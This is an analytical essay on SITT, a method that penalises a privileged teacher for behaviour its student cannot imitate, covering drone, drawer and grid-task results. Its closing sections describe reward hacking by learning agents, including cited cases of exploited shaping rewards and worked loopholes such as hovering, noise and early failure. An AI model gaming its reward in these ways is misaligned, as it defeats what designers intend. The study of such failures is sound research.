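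The agent earns nothing on the long way round until it reaches the goal, while the path gives a reward at every new cell. Messikommer and colleagues conclude that the penalty does not prevent the exploration needed to find the student's best route. That is fair for this maze, but the conditions favoured exploration. The border is always empty and in the same place, and training included a substantial bonus for random actions, which also helps an agent find a distant goal by chance.

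### Turning the camera and uncovering the handle

The drone experiment tests whether the penalty can replace a hand-written reward term for the camera's view. The drone had to follow a velocity command inside a box 30 metres square and 3 metres high, which contained four randomly placed pillars, each with a radius of 1.5 metres. The command always put the drone on course for a possible collision. The teacher received the relative positions of all the pillars, while the student had a colour camera with a limited field of view. The task reward covered progress in the commanded direction, smooth actions, slow rotation and crashes, but had no term for the camera.

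In the drawer experiment, a robot arm had to open the top drawer of a cabinet. The teacher received the exact position of the handle relative to the gripper, while the student had to work it out from an image. Messikommer and colleagues made this difficult by removing the other handles and knobs, which might have revealed the handle's position, turning the cabinet by 60 degrees and raising the arm by 40 centimetres. They also chose a starting position from which an ordinary teacher would consistently block the camera with the arm, and coloured the handle red so that they could easily tell when it was hidden. The experiment can therefore show whether SITT solves this problem, but not how often it occurs in ordinary manipulation.

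The SITT paper compares its method with behaviour cloning, DAgger and three stronger methods, using the same number of rendered images and simulator steps for each. HLRL trains the student on both the task reward and the teacher's actions, and gradually reduces the weight on the teacher's actions. COSIL also uses both, but automatically adjusts the balance to keep the student within a set distance of the teacher. DWBC has a teacher encoder and a student encoder that move towards each other, with a shared policy on top. "SITT without alignment" keeps the shared decoder and feature matching but removes the reward penalty and the direct pull, so the student has no effect on the teacher.

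| Method | Drone: success | Drone: angle between camera and flight direction | Drawer: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.05 ± 0.04 | 75.5° | 0.16 ± 0.15 |
| DAgger | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 78.6° | 0.34 ± 0.31 |
| HLRL | 0.31 ± 0.11 | 61.9° | 0.61 ± 0.22 |
| COSIL | 0.30 ± 0.07 | 69.3° | 0.56 ± 0.21 |
| DWBC | 0.35 ± 0.07 | 46.7° | 0.63 ± 0.18 |
| SITT without alignment | 0.38 ± 0.11 | 63.2° | 0.61 ± 0.18 |
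| SITT | 0.46 ± 0.04 | 32.2° | 0.88 ± 0.07 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across three training runs for the drone and five for the drawer. The numbers here come from the paper's tables. Its text gives different numbers for some drawer results, such as 0.77 for SITT and 0.47 for DAgger.

On the drone task, SITT did almost six times as well as DAgger, but most of that improvement did not come from changing the teacher's reward, since the version without alignment already scored 0.38. Alignment raised the score to 0.46, and with three runs each, a difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in three. The best student still failed more than half its flights, while every teacher succeeded in over 98%.

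The change in how the drone flew is more convincing. Alignment roughly halved the angle between the camera and the direction of flight, from 63.2° to 32.2°, and raised the number of obstacles that came into view during a flight from 2.61 to 3.51. Song and colleagues had to write this behaviour into their reward by hand, but here it appeared without any view term. Messikommer and colleagues give no spread for these measurements, but SITT did better than every other method on both. However, facing forward doesn't guarantee a higher success rate. DWBC pointed the camera much closer to the direction of flight than SITT without alignment did, but succeeded slightly less often.

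The drawer task provides the better evidence that alignment helps the student do the task. With alignment, the success rate rose from 0.61 to 0.88, a difference that would arise by chance in about one in 40 such comparisons. Teachers with alignment kept the handle visible in different ways. One reached down and grasped it from above, and another lowered the first two links of the arm out of the camera's line of sight. Students of teachers without alignment could still succeed fairly often because the cabinet moved only within an area of 30 by 20 centimetres, so they could partly memorise the motion and rely little on the image.

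All the drawer teachers opened the drawer every time, but those trained with alignment consistently earned a higher return than those trained without it. Messikommer and colleagues suggest that an ordinary teacher sometimes makes several attempts to grab the handle, which is hard to copy without knowing exactly where the handle is. A teacher trained to be easy to imitate would learn one reliable grasp. If this is right, the behavior that was easier to imitate also earned more reward in this task, whereas in the maze the teacher had to give up reward to be imitable.

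### Which part of the method helps?

Messikommer and colleagues also trained versions of SITT with parts removed, on the drawer task only. Together with the version without alignment, these give every combination of the reward penalty and the direct pull:

| | No direct pull | Direct pull |
|---|---|---|
| **No reward penalty** | 0.61 ± 0.18 | 0.74 ± 0.08 |
| **Reward penalty** | 0.47 ± 0.37 | 0.81 ± 0.20 |

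The version with both parts used $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, which the paper labels as the default, but the 0.88 in the main results matches the run with $\lambda_1 = 0.05$.

The reward penalty on its own scored lower than no alignment at all, but with a spread of 0.37 over five runs, chance could easily have produced the difference. There is still no sign that changing the reward alone helps. The wide spread also suggests that the student nearly always opened the drawer in some runs and nearly always failed in others.

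The derivation suggests a reason. Without the direct pull, the teacher is penalised for disagreeing but gets no gradient that changes the action it disagreed on. It has to find an imitable grasp by trial and error while the penalty keeps changing as the student learns. The direct pull can work straight away because it moves the teacher's action towards one the student already produces. This may be most of what the teacher needs in the drawer task. The teacher seems to need the opposite in the maze, where the solution is to avoid the states in which the student fails, but nobody has run the same comparison there.

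Removing the shared decoder also lowered SITT's score, to 0.62 ± 0.27, about the same as without alignment. There are too few runs to rank the three components with confidence, but the direct pull and the shared decoder seem to contribute more than the reward penalty at its default weight. Messikommer and colleagues report a 14% drop from removing the penalty, which is the difference between 0.88 and 0.74. The drop from the default's score of 0.81 is half as large.

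The case for the reward penalty improves at lower weights:

| Weight of the reward penalty, $\lambda_1$ | Drawer: success |
|---|---|
| 0 (direct pull only) | 0.74 ± 0.08 |
| 0.025 | 0.95 ± 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 ± 0.07 |
| 0.075 | 0.77 ± 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 ± 0.20 |

The smallest weight tested, 0.025, gave the best result. The difference between 0.95 and 0.74 is hard to attribute to chance, even allowing for 0.025 being the best of four weights, so a small reward penalty appears to help when the direct pull is also present. Larger penalties brought the average back towards the level of the direct pull alone and made results vary much more between runs. The best weight could well be below 0.025, since no weight between zero and 0.025 was tested.

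Messikommer and colleagues read these results as clear robustness to the choice of $\lambda_1$. Mammadov and colleagues, in their November paper, call the same weight sensitive and dependent on the environment. The drawer results partly support both descriptions. Every weight from 0.025 to 0.1 had a higher average than the 0.61 of the version without alignment, but the spread between runs grew from 0.03 to 0.20 over that range. The weight varied far more between tasks, from 0.05 for the drawer to 1.9 in the maze. Part of that difference reflects the different scales of the two task rewards, but the designer still has to find the right value for each new task. The bound doesn't help with this, because SITT discards its constant. Trying each value requires training a teacher and a student again.

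## When does the changed reward stop the teacher from learning the task?

A teacher trained with a disagreement penalty often does the task worse than it would without one, and this can be what the designer wanted. In the lava maze, the student reached the goal because its teacher gave up the reward along the path. The penalty fails if the teacher does worse and the student does no better. It fails completely if the teacher abandons the task, which can happen because doing nothing is easy to copy.

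### Two routes, and the option of standing still

An invented example shows how one penalty can produce any of these results. A short route to a goal takes 20 steps and gives a return of 8. It has three forks where the student can't see which branch is right, so at each fork it gives both branches a probability of one half and disagrees with the teacher by ln 2, or 0.69. A long route takes 40 steps and gives a return of 6, and the student can see the whole way. The teacher can also stand still, for a return of 0 and no disagreement.

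Suppose a wrong turn ends the attempt with no reward. A student that copies the short route then gets past all three forks one time in eight, for an average reward of 1. On the long route it would get 6. If the teacher switches to the long route, it loses 2 and the student gains 5.

If the forks were the only source of disagreement, any λ above 0.96, however large, would make the teacher switch. But students also make small errors where they can see everything. Suppose the student gives a confident teacher's action a probability of 95%. These errors then add about 0.05 to the disagreement at every step. At 92%, they add about 0.08.

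| Teacher's choice | Task return | Total disagreement at 0.05 per step | Total disagreement at 0.08 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 8 | 2.08 + 1.00 = 3.08 | 2.08 + 1.60 = 3.68 |
| Long route | 6 | 2.00 | 3.20 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.05 per step, the short route is worth 8 − 3.08λ to the teacher and the long route is worth 6 − 2λ. The teacher therefore takes the short route when λ is below about 1.85, takes the long route when λ is between about 1.85 and 3, and stands still when λ is above 3.

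At 0.08 per step, no value of λ makes the teacher take the long route. The teacher takes the short route until λ reaches about 2.2, and then it stops moving. The long route beats the short one only when λ is above 4.2, where both are worth much less than standing still.

A fairly small difference in the student's accuracy, 95% or 92%, determines whether the penalty can work. The long route can have the higher penalized reward at some λ only if it gives more task return per unit of disagreement than the short route. It gives 3.0 compared with 2.6 when the student is 95% accurate (0.05 disagreement per step), but 1.9 compared with 2.2 when the student is 92% accurate (0.08 per step).

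### Penalising the teacher for a half-trained student

The 92% student and the 95% student could be the same student at different points in its training. In SITT, the teacher and student policies learn together, and the published algorithm keeps λ fixed throughout training. With λ at 2, the best choice for the teacher in the example is to stand still if the student gives its actions a probability below about 91%. The short route is best between 91% and 95%, and the long route is best above 95%.

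The student may never get that far, because it needs examples of a route to improve on it. Messikommer and colleagues train the student on observations from the teacher's own attempts. In the drawer task they kept only the latest 100,000 images, which cover about 49 of the 1,500 training rounds. If the teacher stopped using one way of reaching for the handle, the last images of it would be gone about 49 rounds later. So if the teacher settles on standing still, the student becomes good at standing still, and the disagreement on both routes stays high.

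The penalty adds together two kinds of disagreement that call for opposite responses. The teacher should avoid the forks, where more training won't help the student, but it should still go where the student is merely inexperienced, because that disagreement will shrink with practice. Inexperience also adds disagreement at every step, so it penalizes long routes most, even those the student could learn to copy perfectly.

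The risk that the teacher won't learn the task is probably greatest partway through training. At the start, the teacher gives similar probabilities to all actions, so even an untrained student's probabilities don't differ much from the teacher's. The difference grows if the teacher starts to strongly favor some actions before the student has learned to imitate it.

### Agents that learned to do nothing

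The average scores in the published SITT experiments show no case of a teacher abandoning the task. But other penalties have caused this. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how a four-legged robot could learn to ignore the reward for following a commanded velocity and stand still, because standing still reduced several penalties at once.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) studied the problem more systematically on 15 simulated control tasks. The task reward was between 0 and 1 at each step, and the researchers subtracted the average size of the agent's action, multiplied by a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1. At a weight of 1, agents that trained on the full reward from the start failed to learn many of the tasks, including making a simulated walker run. Most of the reward they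 earned came from keeping their actions small.

Other agents trained on the task reward alone and switched to the full reward later. At the same penalty weight, they did as well as or better than the agents that faced the penalty from the start on nearly every task. Both groups ended up with the same reward function, so doing nothing can't have been the best behaviour in the tasks that only the switched agents learned. The agents that faced the penalty from the start had got stuck. When Freitag and colleagues reset the networks at the switch, the agents did much worse, while clearing the stored experience made little difference. This suggests that the switched agents did better because they already knew how to do the task. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), which tests a similar two-stage method, also finds the largest benefit at high penalty weights.

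The penalty did little harm in tasks where small actions were useful anyway, such as keeping a pole balanced. Small actions may also have been useful in SITT's drawer task, since teachers with the penalty earned more return there than those without it.

A penalty is especially likely to dominate learning when the agent almost never succeeds. Li and Shi (2026) explain in *RLVP* that if every attempt fails, the task reward is the same for all of them and gives the agent nothing to learn from, but the penalty still varies. The easiest way to reduce the penalty is to stop acting, which they call the inaction trap. They trained a language model to prove theorems with a penalty for invalid proof steps and no reward for finished proofs, and its success rate fell to about zero in all three runs. This is an extreme case, because SITT never removes the task reward. But in a task that gives reward only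 at the goal, a teacher that hasn't yet found the goal has similarly little to learn from the task reward.

These agents had no student, and the rules for their penalties didn't change as they learned. Their results show that a penalty can stop an agent from learning a task, but not how often a disagreement penalty does.

### SITT on four other tasks

The best evidence on that comes from the November paper by Mammadov and colleagues, who tested SITT on the four tasks they used for RAIL. In the fourth task, QuarterCheetah, the student sees only half of the running robot. The first three rows below are success rates and the last is the return.

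| Task | Unmodified teacher | SITT teacher | SITT student | Cloned student | DAgger student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| TunnelVision | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| CollectHealth | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| QuarterCheetah | 2,187 | 963 | 721 | −268 | −484 |

TunnelVision is the clearest success. The teacher lost 5 percentage points and the student gained about 60. The teacher only has to face each cell before stepping into it, so that the student can see what is there. The shortest path has ten steps, and turning before each one would reduce the return by at most 0.10, while reaching the goal earns 1. The teacher can also learn this habit one step at a time, without changing its route.

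In QuarterCheetah, the student did far better with SITT than with cloning, although the teacher lost more than half its return. The SITT student ran forwards, while the cloned student scored below the 0 that a robot would get for never moving. Engineers deploy the student, so the result was worthwhile even though the changed reward seems to have broken the teacher's task learning.

The SITT teacher lost about 1,220 from its original return, though, which was more than it needed to lose for a student to imitate it. Reinforcement learning from the half-image alone reached 1,824, so a student can produce behaviour worth at least that much. A teacher that behaved the same way would have lost only about 360.

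One of the control experiments suggests that some of this loss came from penalising the teacher for disagreeing with a half-trained student. Mammadov and colleagues let the student see the whole robot, which gave it the information it needed, so most of the disagreement presumably came from ordinary errors in learning from images. SITT's teacher still scored about 320 lower than cloning's (1,865 against 2,187), and its student about 390 lower (1,720 against 2,113).

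Unstable training could also account for some of the SITT teacher's loss in performance, if SITT kept the standard learning rate. Training the unmodified QuarterCheetah teacher was unstable at that rate, so Mammadov and colleagues cut it to one fifteenth, but they do not list SITT among the methods that got the lower rate. Instability is less likely to explain the drop from 1,865 to 963, because both of those teachers trained with SITT and the main difference was how much the student could see.

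In Corners, the teacher got slightly worse and the student did no better than with DAgger. The spread in teacher success rates Mammadov and colleagues report would fit four perfect runs and one with a success rate of about 65%. If so, the penalty greatly lowered one teacher's success rate and did not change the others'.

Yet there was a good solution that the student could have copied. The agent starts in the middle of a 9 by 9 grid and has 60 steps to find the target corner. It could walk to one corner and then follow the edge, passing all four corners within 28 steps, and the student could do the same knowing only its position. This route reaches the target in 16 steps on average, while a teacher that knows the target needs 4. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, taking this route would lower the teacher's average return from 0.96 to 0.84.

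The direct walk produces a disagreement of ln 4, or 1.39, at the first step, where the student has to guess among four corners. If the student has already learned the tour, the tour is better for the teacher at any λ above about 0.09, ignoring ordinary errors and discounting. But as in the corridor, the student can't learn the tour until the teacher starts doing it, and the teacher has no immediate reason to start. The low student score suggests that SITT rarely got past this point. Mammadov and colleagues similarly conclude that changing the reward isn't enough when the teacher's extra information leads it to a fundamentally different strategy.

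In CollectHealth, SITT's student collected 49% of the boxes, compared with 84% for plain DAgger, so a designer would have done much better to leave the reward unchanged and use DAgger. The larger problem in this task was probably that the student drifted off course, which a penalty on the teacher doesn't directly address. SITT still did better than cloning, whose student collected 28%, and both SITT and cloning train the student only on states that the teacher visits. Nobody has published a test that combines the penalty with DAgger's extra labels.

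In their May paper, Mammadov and colleagues had already tested SITT on two of these tasks:

| Task | SITT teacher | SITT student | Cloned student |
|---|---|---|---|
| TunnelVision | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| CollectHealth | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

SITT's May scores are close to those in the November paper, but the cloned student did much better in CollectHealth in May, so the penalty's advantage there was only 4 points. This may be partly because the camera turned in 15-degree steps in May and 30-degree steps in November. The May tests did not include a comparison with DAgger. The same researchers ran both sets of tests, so the agreement between the SITT scores is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be.

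### How sensitive is the result to λ?

Mammadov and colleagues tested SITT as a competitor to their own method, on tasks they chose to expose the imitation gap. They trained each method only five times, which is enough to establish the large gain in TunnelVision but not to rank SITT and DAgger in Corners.

In November, Mammadov and colleagues chose SITT's λ by grid search (trying a set of values), and in May they kept the value with the highest performance. This should favour SITT, but it also means the scores show the method near its best, not how it performs with a poorly chosen λ. They call λ sensitive but don't publish the values they tried or the scores of the ones they rejected. It is also unclear whether they tuned both of SITT's weights.

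Messikommer and colleagues found little sensitivity to λ in the drawer task, but they tested only a fourfold range, and every teacher opened the drawer every time, so they never reached a λ at which the teacher stopped learning the task. The drawer reward also includes terms for the gripper's orientation and its distance from the handle, which give the teacher feedback long before it succeeds. In Corners, by contrast, a teacher gets no positive reward until it reaches the target.

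Both groups could be right, because the safe range of λ may depend on the task. The range may be wide when the task reward guides the teacher at every step and the imitable behaviour is close to what the teacher would do anyway. When the teacher has to discover a new strategy, the range may be narrow, or there may be no safe value at all. The experiments fit this explanation, but no one has tested it by running the same sweep of λ on several tasks.

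Messikommer and colleagues also report one case in which the teacher learned the task even though failing early would have avoided all further penalties. In their maze, it could have ended the attempt in the lava for a penalty of only 0.1, but it still learned to walk round to the goal.

### What to watch during training

The total reward can rise while the teacher abandons the task. In the two-route example, suppose that λ is 2 and the student's errors add 0.2 per step. The short route then gives the teacher a total reward of 8 − 12.2 = −4.2, and standing still gives it 0. If the teacher stops moving, the total reward on its training curve rises from −4.2 to 0, while its task return falls from 8 to 0.

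A designer therefore needs to log the task return separately from the penalty. SITT requires an extra step for this, because the published algorithm subtracts the penalty before it stores the reward. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) similarly recommends tracking success and each part of a shaped reward as well as the total.

The student's task return belongs on the same plot as the teacher's return and the imitation gap. Judged only by the fall in the teacher's return, QuarterCheetah would have looked like a failure. A shrinking imitation gap can also hide a failure, because the gap is zero when the teacher and the student both stand still.

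Episode length is another useful sign of whether the teacher is still learning the task, but its interpretation depends on how the task ends. An idle teacher in Corners would use all 60 steps. In CollectHealth, standing still for the full 200 steps loses 10 reward, while hitting a wall loses 5 and ends the episode, so a teacher that had given up on the task would do better to crash, and its episodes would get shorter. QuarterCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length can't be used this way. Longer episodes can also be a good sign, because the teacher may have started searching or taking a longer route that the student can see.

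The timing of movement within an episode can reveal problems that the success rate misses. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a legged robot that received its main reward at the end of the episode and larger penalties while walking. The robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run to the target.

The most informative check is to train with several values of λ, including zero, and plot the teacher's and student's task returns against λ. Total rewards at different values of λ aren't comparable, because λ changes the size of the penalty. Freitag and colleagues therefore recalculated every agent's reward with one fixed weight and also plotted the task reward on its own.

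If the teacher's task return falls a little as λ rises and the student's return goes up, there is a usable range of λ. If the teacher's return drops directly from its original level to what it would get by doing nothing, there may be no good λ. In the example with errors of 0.08 per step, the teacher's return would go from 8 to 0 without passing through 6. In that case, the designer should improve the student's accuracy before trying more values of λ.

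A coarse sweep can also miss the usable range. In the 0.05 example the usable values run from 1.85 to 3, so a designer who tried 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 would wrongly conclude that the penalty doesn't work. Each value also needs several runs, plotted separately, because an average success rate of 0.93 can include one teacher that failed a third of the time. A single run took Mammadov and colleagues one to seven hours on one graphics card, so five runs at each of six values would take 30 to 210 hours.

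## Can a teacher collect the reward for being easy to copy without being so?

No published experiment shows a robot's teacher collecting this reward without being easy to copy. Mammadov and colleagues warned in May 2026 that changing the teacher's reward can lead to reward hacking, but they gave no example. The nearest published case comes from language models. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a teacher trained with a KL term soon became almost identical to its student. The risk for robots is an inference, based on two facts. Other agents have often exploited rewards added to help them learn, and the rewards given to teachers have weak points that can be found with simple arithmetic.

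### Added rewards that agents exploited

In the classic example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, it rode in circles and collected the reward again on each lap.

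In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems and called shaping rewards particularly vulnerable to exploitation. In one case, agents playing StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some units' shields grow back, so the agents let these enemies recover and then damaged them again.

Two of the robotics cases are closer to the teacher's situation, though both are several years old. In the first, people watched a robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. A view reward measures where the camera points, not whether the student can use what the camera shows, so it has a similar weakness.

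In the other case, the reward depends on the difference between two learning agents, much as a disagreement penalty does. In a training method called PAIRED, a third network sets tasks for the two agents and earns more when one does much better than the other. In a robot-control task, this network chose the forces acting on the robot. It appeared to tell the agents apart and push harder on the one that was supposed to do worse, though the developers never fully worked out how. Collusion seems less likely in SITT, because its student learns only to copy the teacher and has no reward of its own to increase.

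Adding another reward term to fix an exploit can also fail. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a language model sometimes left its reasoning section empty. After the researchers added a reward for length, some of the model's answers had extra empty sections.

### What would count as reward hacking by a teacher?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let $J_1$ be the return under the reward the designer really cares about, and $J_2$ the return under the reward used in training. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

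$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, it earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner values cleaning those two rooms twice as much. They prove that, when all stochastic policies are allowed, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant.

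This theorem covers a fixed view bonus, but not SITT's penalty, which depends on the teacher's action probabilities and on a student that keeps changing. It also proves only that a bad pair of policies exists, and training may never reach it.

Choosing $J_1$ is a more basic difficulty. If it is the teacher's task return, SITT is hackable by design, because in the lava maze the shortcut earns more task reward while the way round earns more penalised reward. The method is meant to produce this reversal. The designer cares about the student's task return, so a teacher should count as reward hacking only if its changed reward goes up while the student's task return goes down.

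*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as earning less true reward than a reference policy, which suggests a practical threshold. In a traffic-control example, the policy that maximised the training reward, average speed, did worse on the true reward than typical human driving. For a teacher, the natural reference is a student trained in the same way from a teacher whose reward was not changed.

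By this measure, the average results for SITT show no reward hacking. The student from the full method beat the student from the version without alignment on both the drone and the drawer, and it beat the cloned student on all four of Mammadov and colleagues' tasks. The one lower average came from the drawer experiment with the reward penalty but not the direct pull, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

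Good average results on a few tasks don't rule out loopholes elsewhere. Examples with simplified numbers show five possible loopholes, although nobody has reported a teacher exploiting any of them.

### Hovering to collect the view bonus

Suppose a drone earns 1 for reaching its goal, which ends the flight, and a bonus $b$ at every step on which its camera points the right way. The flight takes 40 steps and the time limit is 200. Flying to the goal earns $1+40b$, while hovering with the camera well aimed earns $200b$. Hovering is better when

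$$b>\frac{1}{200-40}=0.00625$$

This bonus is less than 1% of the goal reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is about 0.0125, because most of the extra bonus arrives late.

A student could copy the hovering perfectly well, so the imitation gap would not reveal the failure.

Rewarding progress makes hovering at the start much less attractive, but it does less to prevent hovering near the end. In the reward that Song and colleagues used, a drone that stopped just short of its last waypoint would keep the progress reward it had already earned. It would give up little more than the 5.5 for passing the waypoint, and the largest view bonus, 0.05 per step, would make up for that in 110 steps. The reward also includes 0.01 times the distance reached, which could reward waiting too. If the distance is in metres, a drone 20 metres along the path gets 0.2 per step from this term, four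 times the largest view bonus.

Song and colleagues' teachers reached the goal in every test run instead of hovering. But the view term may have made some delay worthwhile on the hardest track, where the teacher's lap time rose from 7.78 to 8.52 seconds. The total progress reward is the same at any speed, so discounting is the main reason to hurry, while every extra step adds another view bonus. Turning to face the flight direction could also have slowed the drone, and lap times alone can't separate the two explanations.

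*Autonomous Blimp Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a related but milder behaviour. A blimp trained to stay close to a target tended to hover 5 metres above it, where it already earned a good amount of the hover reward. Stopping short was also sensible because going straight to the target risked overshooting.

### Adding noise to shrink the penalty

For continuous actions, a wider spread σ lowers SITT's disagreement penalty. If the teacher's and the student's preferred actions differ by 0.4, then

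$$\frac{0.4^2}{2\times0.2^2}=2.0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.4^2}{2\times0.8^2}=0.125$$

Raising the spread from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the penalty by a factor of 16. The preferred actions are as far apart as before, so the teacher is no easier to copy.

Whether SITT's teacher could exploit this depends on which updates change σ, a point on which Messikommer and colleagues are inconsistent.

One passage says that the gradient of the disagreement widens σ, the spread of the teacher's actions. If so, the teacher can lower its penalty without becoming easier to copy, because increasing σ reduces the disagreement, most steeply when σ is small. The description of the networks implies instead that only the teacher's ordinary reinforcement learning changes σ. In that case the loophole is mostly closed, even though the reward includes the penalty. PPO treats the reward at each step as a fixed number, and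 in a given state the penalty is the same whichever action the teacher draws, so the update doesn't credit a wider σ with lowering the penalty at that step. Reading the code or plotting σ during training would show which account is right.

Noise also has a cost, because the teacher has to act on its noisy choices. Suppose that it loses $c\sigma^2$ of task reward per step, and write Δ for the difference between the preferred actions. If the teacher can choose σ freely, it minimises

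$$c\sigma^2+\frac{\lambda\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The total cost is lowest at $\sigma^4=\lambda\Delta^2/(2c)$, where it equals $\Delta\sqrt{2c\lambda}$. This minimum still falls as Δ gets smaller, so the teacher keeps some incentive to become easier to copy. Noise weakens that incentive most when the task tolerates imprecise actions. A drone crossing open space can tolerate more noise than a robot gripping a drawer handle.

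Something similar can happen with discrete actions. When the student guesses at a fork, its disagreement with a teacher that always takes the correct branch is 0.69. If the teacher takes the correct branch only 90% of the time, the disagreement drops to 0.37, even though the student is still guessing.

### Finding states where the predicted student is wrong

SITT's penalty depends on the proxy student's predictions. If the proxy wrongly predicts that the student would agree with the teacher, the teacher receives no penalty for behaviour that the student can't copy. Training makes these errors more likely to matter because it steers the teacher towards states with low predicted disagreement, whether or not the prediction is right.

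In the drawer task, though, a common error in the proxy probably wouldn't last long. The 128 robots with cameras took 16 steps per training round, which gave 2,048 new images. If the teacher spent 1% of its time in states where the proxy was wrong, about 20 of those images would show them, and the stored data would soon contain about 1,000 such images. The robots with cameras run the same teacher as all the others, so the teacher can't exploit a state often without also producing the data to correct the proxy.

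Rare states are more of a concern, because one that comes up once in 10,000 steps would get a new image only about every five rounds. That could matter if the state is brief but decisive, such as a recovery from a missed grasp.

More images would not fix every error. The proxy learns by minimising the absolute difference between its features and the student's, so its best prediction is the median. The student's action may vary for reasons missing from the teacher's observations, such as the background of the image. Suppose the student matches the teacher's action a third of the time, goes 0.4 too far left a third of the time, and goes 0.4 too far right the rest. The proxy would predict the teacher's action, giving an estimated disagreement of zero, when the true average disagreement is 1.33 with σ at 0.2.

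Messikommer and colleagues tested the real student on its own images, so the gains they measured on the drone and drawer tasks can't come from a proxy that makes the teacher look easier to copy than it is.

### Failing early to stop the penalty

A penalty at every step can reward a teacher for ending the attempt quickly, just as a bonus at every step can reward it for delaying. In SITT's maze, stepping into lava reduced the teacher's reward by 0.1 and ended the attempt, while each unit of disagreement with the student reduced it by 1.9. A single step with a disagreement above 0.053 therefore reduced the reward more than stepping into lava did. A confident teacher reaches that level whenever the student gives the teacher's action a probability below about 95%.

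Reaching the goal was worth 10, which makes success attractive if the student is reasonably accurate. Suppose the way round takes 40 steps with a disagreement of $d$ at each. Ignoring discounting, it is better than stepping straight into the lava when

$$10-1.9\times40\,d>-0.1$$

This holds when $d$ is below about 0.13, which means the student gives the teacher's action a probability of at least 88%. If the student is less accurate, the teacher would earn more by failing immediately than by succeeding.

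The maze teacher learned to go round anyway. Its bonus for random actions may have helped by stopping it from becoming confident long before the student could keep up. Randomness might therefore be useful early in training, even though it would be a loophole at the end.

In the drone task, a teacher could also have tried to avoid disagreement with the student by crashing slowly. Messikommer and colleagues multiplied the crash penalties by speed, so hitting the ground reduced the reward by 5 times the drone's speed. A drone that sank to the ground at 0.1 metres per second would lose only 0.5, and if that ended the attempt, it would avoid all later disagreement. Every teacher succeeded in more than 98% of flights, so this can't have been common.

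SITT's teacher can also rarely have failed early in CollectHealth. Mammadov and colleagues scored any attempt that ended against a wall as zero, whatever the agent had collected by then. The teacher averaged 0.93, so at most about 7% of its attempts can have ended that way.

### One hidden choice in Corners

In Corners, a teacher can keep most of its reward while remaining very hard to copy, without any noise, faulty prediction or early exit. Only the teacher knows which corner is the target, while the student observes its position and previous action.

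A teacher that heads straight for the target makes four diagonal moves. The student has to guess the first, so the disagreement there is ln 4, or 1.39. After that, the student can infer the direction from the previous action, or from the agent's position, which is now on the diagonal that leads to the target. The disagreement can therefore be zero for the other three moves.

This works only while the teacher is acting, because the teacher's first move reveals the target. When the student acts alone, it has to guess, so it picks a corner at random, walks there confidently and is right a quarter of the time. The cloned student's success rate of 0.24 is very close to this.

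Dharna and colleagues describe a related effect in CycleGAN, an image system that turned aerial photographs into maps and back again. It encoded details of the photograph as faint patterns in the map, which made the reconstructed photograph look better than the map should have allowed. In Corners, the teacher's move carries the private information into the student's next observation, and most of the copying then looks perfect.

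The alternative is the tour of all four corners, which the student can copy from its position alone.

| | Straight to the target | Tour of the corners |
|---|---|---|

| Teacher's task return, undiscounted | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Total disagreement once the student has learned | 1.39 | 0 |
| Success rate of that student | 25% | 100% |

Without discounting, the tour becomes the better choice when λ is above about 0.09. Mammadov and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which raises the threshold. The discounted return for reaching the target on step $k$ is

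$$\gamma^{k-1}-(1-\gamma^k)$$

which averages 0.93 for the straight walk and 0.72 for the tour. The tour now costs 0.21, and λ has to exceed about 0.15.

When λ is below the threshold, the teacher earns the most by staying hard to copy. At a λ of 0.05, the weight SITT used for the drawer, the straight walk has an undiscounted return of 0.89 after the penalty, compared with 0.84 for the tour. The teacher loses only 0.07 to the penalty, and the student still fails 75% of the time.

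The problem gets worse with more possible targets. A single hidden choice among $n$ equally likely options adds ln $n$ to the disagreement, while the student's chance of guessing correctly is 1/$n$. With 100 targets, the student would succeed 1% of the time, but the disagreement would be only 4.6, little more than three times its value with four targets. KL divergence measures how surprising the teacher's action is to the student, but not how much reward depends on that action.

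Above the threshold the reward favours the tour, but training may still not find it. SITT's student scored 0.37 on average, and Mammadov and colleagues report an upward spread of only 0.10 over the five runs. If the student had been perfect in even one run, that spread would have been at least 0.28, so training didn't find the complete tour in any of them.

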